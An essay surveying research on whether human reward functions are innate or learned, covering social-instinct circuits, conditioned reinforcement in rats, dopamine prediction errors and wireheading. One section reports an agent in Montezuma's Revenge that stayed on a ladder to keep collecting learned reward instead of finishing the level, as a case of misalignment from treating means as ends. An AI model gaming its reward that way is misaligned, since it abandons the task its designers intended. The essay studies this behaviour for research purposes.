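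A discussion of *The heritability of human values* quotes the objection that it "seems intractable for the genome to scan a human brain" and find the concept of death, so genes cannot directly make people afraid of dying. The same reasoning applies to being admired, having high status or betraying a partner. An engineer who wants an AI system to value trees has a similar problem, because the system will form its own concept of a tree during training and the engineer cannot know beforehand where in the system that concept will be.

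Genes probably could not target a circuit at the concept of a person by its location in the cortex, even if the concept usually ends up in roughly the same region. People who are blind from birth use parts of the cortex very differently from sighted people, yet they care about others all the same. A rough location would also not be precise enough. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) gives the example of hearing from Jun that Xiu finds you cute, which might feel quite different from hearing the same about Fang, although the two thoughts consist of generally the same kinds of information.

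If the objection is right, an innate reward function can cover sweetness, injury and perhaps the sight of a smiling face, but friendship and admiration can have only learned value. Butlin includes "some social interactions" in the human reward function, and the objection would limit these to interactions that the brain can recognize from simple sensory cues.

Byrnes accepts the premise that genes cannot locate learned concepts, and calls this the "symbol grounding problem". He argues that they don't need to, because the brain can learn to connect these concepts to rewards during life if genes provide the right teaching signals.

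### From a spider to a friend

The reply starts with innate detectors that respond to crude cues. One might respond to things that move like spiders. Others respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and together they turn on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). At this stage, the flag turns on only when a person can see, hear or touch someone else.

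Next comes a predictor, which learns what kinds of activity in the cortex go with a detector's response. In its simplest form, it adds up the active patterns, giving each a weight:

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here xᵢ is 1 if pattern i is active and 0 if it is not, and p is the prediction. Let y be 1 when the spider detector responds and 0 when it does not. After each occasion, the predictor corrects its weights:

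wᵢ becomes wᵢ + α(y − p)xᵢ

Suppose that pattern 387,294 is this person's concept of a spider. The pattern is active whenever the person notices a spider, so its weight rises towards 1, just as the value of the sound did for the mouse. Genes supplied y and the learning rule but no information about pattern 387,294. In another person the concept might be pattern 12, and the same process would raise that pattern's weight instead.

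Once the weight is high, the concept alone can set off the innate reaction. If someone says there is a spider behind you, the detector has nothing to respond to, but the predictor's output triggers the same alarm. Similarly, the flag for other people can come on when you think of a friend miles away.

It matters whether this generalization happens before or after the reward signal. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes imagines a brain in which learned values carry over from a visible spider to a hidden one, but rewards do not. The thought of the hidden spider would be unpleasant at first. But no negative reward would follow while the spider stayed out of sight, so prediction errors would soon erase the negative value, and a person could solve the problem by closing their eyes. In Byrnes's scheme, the predictor comes before the reward signal, so the thought of the spider produces an actual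 negative reward and the learned value stays negative.

The predictor could also lose what it has learned, because y is 0 whenever someone thinks about spiders without seeing one. Byrnes suggests that the brain prevents this by changing α so that the predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to what they see. When the person remembers or imagines something, the predictor still gives an output, but its weights don't change. A related mechanism deals with false associations. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the brainstem forces their attention onto the spider, so the predictor connects the alarm with spiders and not with the singer.

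The hardest part concerns other people's feelings, which no sense organ detects. The steering subsystem has direct access to some states of your own body, such as arousal and pain, so another predictor can learn which patterns in the cortex go with your own pleasure or stress. Byrnes proposes that when you notice another person, the flag withdraws your attention from your own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the patterns in your cortex that represent feelings reflect the person you are looking at. If Zoe looks stressed, the pattern for stress becomes active and the predictor responds as it would to your own stress. Because the flag is on at that moment, the steering subsystem can treat this response as information about Zoe.

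Such a circuit could respond to what Zoe feels but not to what she sees or thinks. The steering subsystem has innate signals for pleasure and arousal, but it has none for saxophones, even if you work out that she is looking at one.

Byrnes then adds two further quantities. One runs from positive for a friend to negative for an enemy, and the other is how much the encounter raises your arousal, which reflects how important it seems. The proposed reward is roughly

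r = f × a × p

where f is the friend-or-enemy setting, a is arousal, and p is now the pleasure (or, if negative, the displeasure) that the other person seems to feel. With f at +1, a at 2 and p at −0.5, a friend's distress gives a reward of −1. If f is −1, the same distress in an enemy gives +1, which is schadenfreude.

This still leaves the desire for admiration. Byrnes's answer is that the circuit responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, or when someone comes up and says hello. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about you, so the pleasure that the circuit picks up is often pleasure at you. People whose rewards follow this pattern will learn to want others to like and admire them, even though no innate circuit contains the concept of admiration. *Social drives 1* sorts the results into four kinds of reward:

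| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick fights with them |

### How much of this is conjecture

The first two steps are enough to refute the claim that innate circuits could never respond to learned concepts. They require only a crude detector and a predictor that learns from its errors, and brains very probably have both. A weaker version of the objection still holds, and Byrnes accepts it. In a later post on social status, Byrnes argues that genes cannot make people want status "specifically" and can at best produce a reward that tends to go with it. Such rewards should also misfire, as human sympathy seems to. People feel sorry for teddy bears, and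 they can stop feeling sorry for a suffering person by looking away. Other theories of sympathy could also explain this.

The later steps are much less secure. Byrnes calls the crude detectors and the predictors "rock-solid", is fairly confident about the use of attention, and describes the specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes believes the neurons for the friend-or-enemy setting are "not yet known to science" and says the mechanism by which someone's bad behavior moves them from friend towards enemy is not worked out. The setting matters because it determines whether another person's pain is bad or good.

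Animal experiments are inconclusive. Rats will free a trapped rat, but only one they are friendly with, and a circuit like the one Byrnes proposes would produce this behavior. But as Byrnes says, rats might simply find the squeaks of a happy rat rewarding, which would require only a crude squeak detector and no ability to read feelings.

Alternatively, empathy may need no special circuit. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that it arises when a brain learns to predict its own rewards, because a friend's pain resembles your own and the brain's predictions about one carry over to the other. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. This is a fair objection to the idea that empathy would last without further support, since a friend's injury is not usually followed by pain of your own. But it shows only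 that something has to maintain the response, and Byrnes's circuit is one candidate among several.

Byrnes has also revised the theory repeatedly. In the 2024 paper, he replaced an earlier claim that people want admiration mainly from those they admire with the claim that they want it from those who seem important to them. In June 2026, he added a note to the older essay *Valence & Liking / Admiring* advising people not to bother reading it. The May 2026 version of the social-instincts paper still has "a sketch" in its title. Byrnes made these revisions mostly by reflecting on everyday experience, which is a weak test because a flexible theory can fit so much of it.

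A better test would be to find the brainstem cells that detect faces, trace their connections, and check whether any of the cells they connect to also respond when the animal merely expects company. Byrnes also predicts that people with generally low arousal care more about status, relative to compassion, than others do, but he calls this a weak prediction and has not checked it.

If the theory is correct, it also complicates the claim that reward functions are innate. The detectors and the circuit may be innate, but the predictors are learned, and they help determine which events produce a reward signal. A compliment in Finnish can please only someone who understands Finnish. In Byrnes's account, the pleasure includes a true reward signal as well as learned value, so learning Finnish changes what a person's brain rewards, even though the innate circuit stays the same.

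## The case that people acquire new rewards

In Byrnes's account, learning changes which events set off innate rewards. Other researchers go further and argue that learning can make an outcome rewarding in itself, even after the rewards that first made it attractive are gone. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) defends this view by reviewing experiments on rats, pigeons, children and adults.

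Rigoli starts with a model-based learner, which looks ahead through a tree of possible outcomes and scores each one. Someone who wants chocolate might score the fridge at 0 and the chocolate bar inside it at 10. The person values the chocolate for itself, as an end, and the fridge only as a means of getting it. Rigoli asks whether an outcome that starts at 0 can become an end.

On this view, learning adds to an innate base. Rigoli's base includes food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. It also includes company, because very young children in every culture studied seek to bond and work with adults, and novelty, because they often explore new things for no other benefit. This base provides the unlearned standard that some argue has to come first. The strength of these innate rewards can still change with experience. For example, repeated use changes how much a drug attracts people, and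 rats have to learn what food is worth to them when they are full.

### Working for a light after the food has gone bad

A rat will press a lever to turn on a light that used to come before food, but it may only be hoping for the food. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, separated the two possibilities in three steps:

1. Rats saw a visual cue, which sugar water always followed.
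2. The rats received the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them ill and turned them against it.
3. The rats got a lever that turned on the cue but never delivered sugar water.

The rats still pressed the lever that produced the cue. If the cue had been only a means to sugar water, they would have had no reason to press it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

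The 2005 experiment introduced the lever last, which matters because rats with practice at pressing a lever may keep pressing it out of habit. *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* (2020) describes rats that had long practice at choosing between a lever for saccharin, a sweetener, and a lever for cocaine, and mostly chose saccharin. Injections of lithium chloride then cut some rats' saccharin drinking from 26.9 ml to 4.3 ml, but with both levers disconnected, these rats pressed the saccharin lever as much as the others did. This looks like habit, so we need not suppose that pressing had become rewarding. The rats in the 2005 experiment had no such habit, because they had never pressed a lever for sugar water.

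In experiments Robert Rescorla published in 1980, rats first learned that a light came before food. They then heard a tone before the light, without food, and began to respond to the tone as well. When Rescorla made the food unattractive, the rats stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Rigoli infers that they valued the tone entirely for itself, although no food had ever followed it. In similar experiments with electric shocks, rats learned to fear a cue that came before a shock, and then a second cue that had only ever come before the first. After seeing the first cue many times without a shock, they stopped fearing it but still feared the second.

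However, Rescorla measured reactions to the tone, and nobody has yet tested whether rats would work to hear such a tone after the food associated with it has lost its appeal.

The order of training also matters. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* (2020), rats learned that one neutral cue came before another, and only later learned that the second cue brought food. The second cue had no value when the two occurred together, so the first could not have picked up value from it. The rats responded to the first cue anyway, so they had presumably combined the two facts. They responded to it less when the food became unattractive, so this cue worked as a means to the food.

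Evidence from brain damage also distinguishes the two kinds of value. Burke and colleagues reported in 2008 that the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, helps rats use the link between a cue and its food but does not represent the cue's own value.

Rigoli suggests that evolution favored acquired ends because they make planning easier. A hunter cannot work through every possible sequence of events up to the final meal. If something nearly always leads to food, it is simpler to pursue that thing without planning the steps after it. Money is a modern example. Rigoli also speculates that people generalize from concrete ends to abstract ones, though nobody has tested this. Someone who has come to value religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to their parents might infer that what they value is respect for tradition, and then pursue it in new situations.

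### Wanting what other people want

In Rigoli's second process, imitative incentive learning, a person works out what someone else wants and starts to want it too. This process doesn't require pairing with an innate reward.

In a 1961 experiment, Albert Bandura and colleagues let children watch an adult attack a doll without being rewarded or punished. The children later attacked the doll more than children who had not watched an adult. Some imitation is automatic copying of movements, and some is a way of bonding with the person copied. Neither explains cases in which children pursue the same result in their own way when the other person is absent. Rigoli proposes that the children inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll and adopted that aim.

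A good test would need an outcome that the observer doesn't care about at first and has never seen lead to anything else. The observer should also do nothing but watch, so that nobody can reward them for going along. Most of the studies that Rigoli reviews fail on one of these points:

| Study | What happened | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Aarts and colleagues, 2004 | People who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money harder | This happened only in people who already cared about money |
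| Garvert and colleagues, 2015 | People chose between sooner and larger payments for a partner, and their own preferences moved towards the partner's | The partner's feedback may have rewarded them for choosing that way |
| Najar and colleagues, 2020 | People came to prefer symbols that they had seen someone else choose | The symbols paid money, so people may have learned only which one paid more |

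The best evidence is Greer and Singer-Dudek's 2008 study of children aged three to five. The children received a plastic disc for each correct answer in a task, but the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children did to get them. When the first group returned to a task, the discs improved their performance.

Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end in themselves, because the children had never seen them lead to anything else. This goes a little too far, since a four-year-old who sees other children collecting discs might reasonably suppose that the discs are useful, or might want what the others have. The conclusion would be more convincing if the children kept working for discs when they were alone, weeks after learning that the discs bought nothing.

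### Keeping a caregiver's rewards

Parents reward children with smiles and praise, but even when no parent is there, the children often keep behaving as they were taught. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a computer model of how this could happen.

The learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. It receives a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward. For the first 6,000 episodes, a simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. After the caregiver leaves, an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops going to the green square, because it is still penalized for each step forward and no longer receives any reward.

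A second learner also trains a neural network to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. When the caregiver leaves, the network's prediction takes the place of the missing reward:

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

U is the total reward, Rₑ is the penalty for moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of Rₛ. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. After the caregiver left, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also use Rᵢ to learn new behavior. After training with one obstacle, it learned by itself to deal with five, and did about as well as a learner that still received the caregiver's rewards.

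Here, learning creates something that functions as r, and not only as V. But the new reward lasts because the designers chose to have the network stop learning after it had learned from the caregiver's rewards, so thousands of unpraised visits to the green square don't change it. The model therefore shows that a learner can acquire a lasting reward, but not that children do.

This can go wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the learner moved in loops that the network scored highly. The learner's internal reward rose while it reached the green square less and less often.

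### Goals as a source of reward

People work hard to finish crosswords and marathons that bring them little else. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, propose that people set themselves goals, such as becoming a lawyer or being financially secure, and that reward is progress towards them. If d is the distance between a person's current state and the state they want, then

reward = d before the action − d after it

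The distance can combine several goals. If it is measured in a straight line, a unit of progress earns more reward on the goal that is further away. Suppose a student is 3 units short of her career goal and 4 units short of the friendships she wants, so her distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. One unit of progress on her career reduces it to √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47, a reward of 0.53. One unit of progress on friendship reduces it to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, a reward of 0.76.

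Juechems and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money based on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in an area at the front of the brain tracked how much each choice corrected the imbalance rather than the total number of animals. This fits the proposal, but people also earned more money by keeping the numbers balanced.

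There is more direct evidence that goals affect the reward signal. In 2023, Molinaro and Collins, in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, asked 50 people to learn which symbols paid the most points. There were two sets of three symbols, and in each set the symbols paid about 14, 50 and 86 points. Sometimes all three symbols in a set appeared together, and sometimes only two. In the first set, the middle symbol often appeared with just the low one, so it was often the best choice available. In the second set, it often appeared with just the high one instead. Both middle symbols paid 50 on average, but people did not treat them alike:

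| | Middle symbol that was often the best choice | Middle symbol that was never the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| How often people chose it in the final test | 57% | 36% |
| How often people chose it over the other middle symbol | 76% | 24% |
| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | 55.65 | 38.9 |

Molinaro and Collins explain this by adding a reward for reaching the goal of picking the best symbol:

reward = ω × goal + (1 − ω) × points

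The goal term is 1 if the person chose the best symbol available and 0 if not. Its weight, ω (omega), averaged 0.46. If the points are scaled so that 86 counts as 1, a payment of 50 counts as 0.58, and its reward is 0.77 when it is the best available and 0.31 when it isn't. Under a rival theory, people judge each payment by where it falls between the lowest and highest in its set. That theory predicts the same reward for 50 in both sets, because both ran from 14 to 86. The goal model described 83% of participants best and the rival 9%, and the results held in two further groups.

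This is good evidence that the reward signal depends on what someone is trying to do, but weaker evidence that people acquire new ends. The same innate reward for success might apply to any goal a person takes on, and the goal itself might be a means to something else. Rigoli avoids the word "goal" for this reason. Someone who follows instructions in a laboratory may only want to feel capable, escape boredom or please the experimenter.

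Reinforcement learning normally explains goals by the reward they bring, but Juechems and Summerfield explain reward by goals, so they also need another account of where goals come from to avoid circularity. They think that the targets for hunger and thirst are innate. They suggest that ambitions such as becoming a lawyer come from reasoning about simpler needs and from the influence of friends and advertising, and are partly arbitrary, but they admit that "we do not know how goals are computed". If the ambitions do come from reasoning about simpler needs, they may be means of meeting those needs rather than new rewards.

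### The reply: a stored value

Someone who thinks all rewards are innate can accept every result with rats. The light still has a high learned value because sugar water used to follow it. Turning it on therefore produces a positive prediction error even though r is 0, and the rat presses again. The illness did not lower this value, because a model-free learner revises its stored value for the light only after seeing the light again. Temporal-difference learning thus predicts the 2005 result without any new reward.

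The tone likewise gained a stored value while the light was still valuable, and what later happened to the food could not change that value.

*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) uses a similar distinction to explain what desires are. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had argued that desiring something means that the brain's reward system treats it as a reward when it arrives. Pober argues that it means the system expects a reward from it. In Pober's example, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs but tries them out of politeness and loves them, so her reward system treats them as a reward it had not expected. If desires are expectations, people can acquire any number of new desires while their innate reward function stays the same, so the undisputed fact that people come to want new things is not evidence that they acquire new rewards.

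If the light has only a stored value, that value should fade when nothing follows the light. With a learning rate of 0.1, the light loses a tenth of its remaining value each time, so almost none is left after 50 presses. If the light had become a reward, r itself would be positive and the rat could keep pressing indefinitely. Barto noted, and Rigoli accepts, that conditioned reinforcers do lose their power in this way, which favors the stored-value account.

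The first of Rigoli's two answers concerns what counts as a reward. Rigoli agrees that the light gets its value from model-free learning, but argues that this value then enters the reward function that the animal uses to plan. Rigoli calls it "too strict" to exclude stored values from a reward function by definition, because a learned reward would be exactly the value that something has apart from what it leads to.

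This works better for planning than for learning. A chess program that cannot search to the end of the game may look several moves ahead and score the positions it reaches with a learned estimate. When the program plans, a high estimate serves as the goal. But wins and losses still correct the estimate, so winning remains the standard. Likewise, if the light gradually loses its value when no food follows, food is still the rat's standard. In that case the light would have only learned value under Butlin's definition, because the definition concerns learning, not planning.

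Rigoli's second answer is that extinction may hide a value without erasing it. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one cage often responds again in another cage, or after some time has passed. But a learner that stored separate values for separate places would do the same, so this favors neither side. Nobody has checked whether acquired rewards return in this way. Rigoli also points out that people tend to keep the ethical values they formed when young. But friends and family usually go on rewarding those values, so we can't tell whether they would persist without that reward.

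A longer version of Rescorla's experiment could separate the two accounts. Suppose that the light starts with a value of 1 and the tone with 0, and the experimenter keeps playing the tone before the light without food. If the light has only a stored value, that value drains away while the tone is still learning from it. If the light is a reward worth 1 in itself, it can go on teaching. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the value of the tone would be:

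| Pairings of tone and light without food | If the light has only a stored value | If the light has become a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 0.270 | 0.878 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.995 |

The two accounts' predictions are similar after a few pairings, but after fifty, the tone's value is nearly 0 on one account and nearly 1 on the other.

A stored value should decline with each unrewarded repetition, however strong it was at the start, whereas an acquired reward should persist through hundreds of unrewarded repetitions in many settings and keep giving value to new things. Long training makes ordinary lever pressing resistant to devaluation, and Rigoli suggests it might do the same for conditioned reinforcers, but this also needs testing.

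### Why behavior alone may not decide

Even complete knowledge of an animal's behavior might not reveal its rewards. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that very different reward functions can have the same best policies. Take any reward function R and give each state s a number Φ(s), written with the Greek letter phi. Then change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

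The best policies stay the same whatever numbers Φ contains, because the additions cancel. Entering a state adds its Φ, discounted by one step, and leaving it subtracts the same amount. Over a whole life, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change. If an episode ends, this requires Φ to be 0 in the final state.

Suppose a mouse starts in a hall next to a lit room, with food beyond the room. The mouse can wait in the hall or enter the lit room, and from the lit room it can go back or go on to the food. Reaching the food ends the episode. Food is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 0.5 for the lit room and 0 elsewhere.

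| Move | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to lit room | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Lit room back to hall | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lit room to food | 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

With the new rewards, the mouse enjoys the lit room and gets only half as much from the food, but going straight to the food still gives a return of 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. In the last column of the next table, the lit room instead gives a simple bonus of 0.5 for each entry, with no penalty for leaving.

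| Plan | Original reward | With Φ | With a simple bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the food | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Return to the hall once, then go to the food | 0.729 | 0.729 | 1.634 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 0 | 2.63 |
| Wait in the hall forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher could not tell the first two reward functions apart by watching trained mice. Making the food worthless would not help, because every plan would then have a return of 0 under both. The mice might learn at different speeds, since a mouse that enjoys the lit room gets its first reward sooner. But a mouse that began with a high learned value for the lit room could also learn quickly.

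The simple bonus, by contrast, keeps the mouse away from the food forever. Behavior can therefore reveal an acquired reward if an animal gives up innate rewards for it and has had plenty of time to correct its learned values. The rats that pressed for a light may have met the first condition, but they did not meet the second.

### When a means becomes an end

The example of the mouse that goes back and forth closely resembles the central example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the paper on AI systems whose estimates of human reward are partly estimates of value. Both have three states. In the paper's example, the agent waits in the first state, with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε (epsilon). It then reaches a halfway state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or go on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, M, and from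 there the agent returns to the waiting state.

The best policy is always to move on, which earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step on average. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, that is 0.97. The halfway state is unpleasant but has a high value, because the goal comes next. Now suppose that the system's estimate consists of 95% reward and 5% value:

| | Waiting | Halfway | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
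| Value, compared with waiting | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| Estimate (95% reward, 5% value) | 0 | 3.9 | 99.95 |

A system trained on the estimate stays halfway forever, even though the estimate looks nearly right because it scores the goal about 25 times as high as the halfway state. The goal is hard to reach again, while the agent can stay halfway indefinitely, so under the estimate moving on earns about 1.02 per step and staying halfway earns 3.9. The true reward for staying halfway is −1 per step, the worst possible result. The paper proves that this happens however small the share of value in the estimate, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

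The proof covers only this example, but the same thing has happened in a video game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get the key needed to complete the level. Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2018 that an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game, while staying on the ladder let the agent continue to receive reward. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the problem is likely when the real goal is hard to revisit and some step on the way to it is easy to repeat but unrewarding in itself.

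Human life often meets both conditions. A student can graduate only once but can keep taking courses for decades. If learning regularly turned means into full and permanent ends, many people would get stuck at the halfway point, and there would have been selection pressure against it. Rigoli's argument that acquired ends make planning easier therefore needs some limit on those ends. The value of an acquired end might fade when nothing follows, as a stored value does. Or people might be rewarded only for progress, as Juechems and Summerfield propose, in which case going back and forth would yield no net reward, because each retreat subtracts as much as the next advance adds.

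## The case that nothing in people plays the whole role of reward

Those who think people acquire new rewards and those who think all rewards are innate both assume that a person has a reward function, but Butlin is not sure of this. If people's several learning systems use different reward functions, then a person has no single reward function. Butlin adds that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of how people learn and choose, in which case they may have no reward function at all.

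### Several learning systems

Several learning systems could share one reward function. The overtrained rats that pressed out of habit used a different method from the rats that stopped when the pellets went bad, but both methods could have learned from the same taste of sugar. The systems would have separate reward functions only if they assigned different reward values to the same event.

There is better evidence for separate teaching signals. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (2020) proposes that the brain's habit system learns to predict what the animal will do in a given situation, rather than learning from reward. Its prediction error is the difference between the action taken and the habitual one. The error is large the first time a mouse turns left at a fork and almost zero by the hundredth, whether or not turning left ever leads to reward.

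*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) reports a signal like this in mice that chose between actions based on a sound. Dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum tracked how unexpected a movement was, and altering this activity showed that it strengthens whatever link between sound and action the mouse keeps repeating. The signal carries no information about whether the outcome was good, so it is not a second reward function. It could not teach mice to get rewards on its own, but it made responses more stable once the ordinary reward prediction error had helped establish them.

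Sripada argues that, despite this variety, people rely on a common currency of value, a single scale that represents how much better one good is than another, even for goods as different as food, money and safety. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of snacks, attractive faces and moral outcomes alike. This activity also predicts the rates at which people trade such goods for each other. A shared scale is also efficient, because a brain without one would need to store 4,950 separate tradeoffs for 100 goods, one for each pair, and revise 99 of them whenever a single good changed.

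Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv object that some learning methods never compute the value of an option. A policy gradient learner stores only a weight for each action, which sets how often it takes that action. In rock-paper-scissors it ends up with a weight of 1/3 for each move, which doesn't show how good the moves are. Sripada replies that the learner still uses value earlier, when it adjusts the weights. Suppose a trip to the river brings water worth 3 and a narrow escape from a crocodile worth −5. The total is −2, so the learner lowers the weight on going to the river, but it could not compute that total without a common scale for the two outcomes. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, also conclude that these methods are not really free of value.

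Sripada also proposes that when two systems' outputs cannot be compared directly, the brain can compare the systems' past accuracy, speed and effort instead. For example, a planning system might rate option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a policy gradient system only selects B, without rating either option. In experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, people planned more when more was at stake, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. This is better explained by people weighing the benefits of planning against the effort than by a simple rule of planning whenever the stakes are high.

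*Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* concludes that some systems may contain a common currency, but that a single currency probably does not resolve conflicts between them. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that there is no universal scale and that people can compare options only in some particular respect.

There are also mathematical limits on what a single reward function can capture. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) discuss a proof by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function can represent an agent's preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Someone who cannot rank justice against happiness may have no preference without being indifferent.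 If they were indifferent, slightly more happiness would settle the choice, and for many people it does not.

Sripada can reply that the axioms apply to utility in economics, which summarizes consistent preferences, whereas the common currency is a quantity in the brain that influences choices and can make them inconsistent. This reply defends the idea of a common currency, but not the idea that one reward function defines everything a person pursues.

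A common currency would not prove that people have a single reward function. Someone with two jobs earns dollars from both, although the employers reward different things. Similarly, a brain could compare values on one scale after learning them from different rewards. A common currency therefore doesn't settle Butlin's doubt, but the doubt does little to weaken the claim that rewards are innate, because a person could have several reward functions, all of them innate.

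### Dopamine after thirty years

Much of the reason for thinking that brains contain a reward signal came from the match between dopamine and the prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the original finding among the most replicated in neuroscience. Steinberg and colleagues added causal evidence in 2013. When they artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in a blocking experiment, the rats learned about the added cue, which blocking normally prevents.

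Other results fit less well with the idea that dopamine signals reward prediction error. Dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and some dopamine pathways show nothing like a reward prediction error. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. The release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. Dopamine may therefore signal many kinds of surprise.

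A more radical rival is retrospective learning, in which an animal receives a reward and then works out what usually precedes it, whereas temporal-difference learning works forwards from a cue to the reward it predicts. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested the two accounts in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, using thirsty mice that heard a tone before each drop of sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other waited 600.

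| | 60 seconds between trials | 600 seconds between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per day | 50 | 6 |
| Trials before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Trials before the mice licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |

Both groups needed about the same total time to learn, so nine out of ten trials in the first group added nothing. A retrospective model predicts this, but the standard rule does not, because its learning rate α is a free parameter with no fixed relation to the time between rewards.

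Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards without a cue weakened a learned association more than extra rewards with a different cue, and took this as evidence against the retrospective model. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) offers another explanation, that the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent, which would have protected the association. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to greatly improve the temporal-difference framework or to abandon it.

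Either way, this would change the account of how animals learn more than the account of what they find rewarding. An animal that learns retrospectively still has to pick out sugar water as an event worth explaining. But if dopamine also responds to errors about neutral cues, a burst of dopamine is no longer good evidence that an animal has found something rewarding, which makes it harder to discover what a reward function contains.

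### Is reward what people pursue?

Even if people have a single, innate signal that teaches them values, it must also be what they try to get if it is to count as reward in the theory. De Font-Reaulx raises two objections to the idea that people try to get this signal.

One objection to the idea of an innate human reward function is that it is reductionist. If people aim to maximize signals from food, sex and the avoidance of harm, then science, love and greatness are only roundabout ways of getting those signals. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure.

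The other objection concerns wireheading, which means stimulating the reward signal directly. Suppose ordinary life brings a reward of 1 per step and pressing a button brings 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the return is 100 for a lifetime of pressing and 10 for ordinary life, so the ideal agent never stops pressing. People regard behavior like this as a disorder. De Font-Reaulx's example is compulsive doomscrolling, which people can resist when they reflect on it.

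How far this applies to pleasure depends on what pleasure is. Butlin points out that if pleasure is reward itself, then any very pleasant life is a high-reward life, even one spent in the Experience Machine. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several, a very pleasant life need not be a high-reward one.

Both objections assume that an agent that learns from reward also aims at it. The AI researcher Alex Turner rejected this assumption in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. An artificial agent that gets reward for picking up trash may therefore come to care about picking up trash and never think about reward. The essay is mainly about artificial agents, but the argument applies to people to the extent that they learn the same way.

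Byrnes makes a similar argument about brains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. People judge plans by values they have learned and cannot consult their reward function directly while planning. Reward only corrects those values afterwards. Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone has a weak drive to wirehead, in that they would like more reward if nothing else changed, but that almost nobody wants only reward.

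Part of Byrnes's explanation works like blocking. A child learns early on that candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, they learn that certain signals in the brain predict it too. Because candy already predicts the reward, no prediction error is left to make the brain signals attractive. Timing may also matter, because the brain tends to give credit to whatever came slightly before the reward, and the reward signal comes too late.

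This explains why someone can believe that a drug would be intensely rewarding and still not want it. A person who has tried the drug is less protected, because the experience can produce a large prediction error and teach them to want more. Given enough experience of everything, a good reinforcement learner's values would match its rewards, including the reward from the button. Turner and Byrnes therefore show that people need not pursue reward, but they do not identify what people should count as success.

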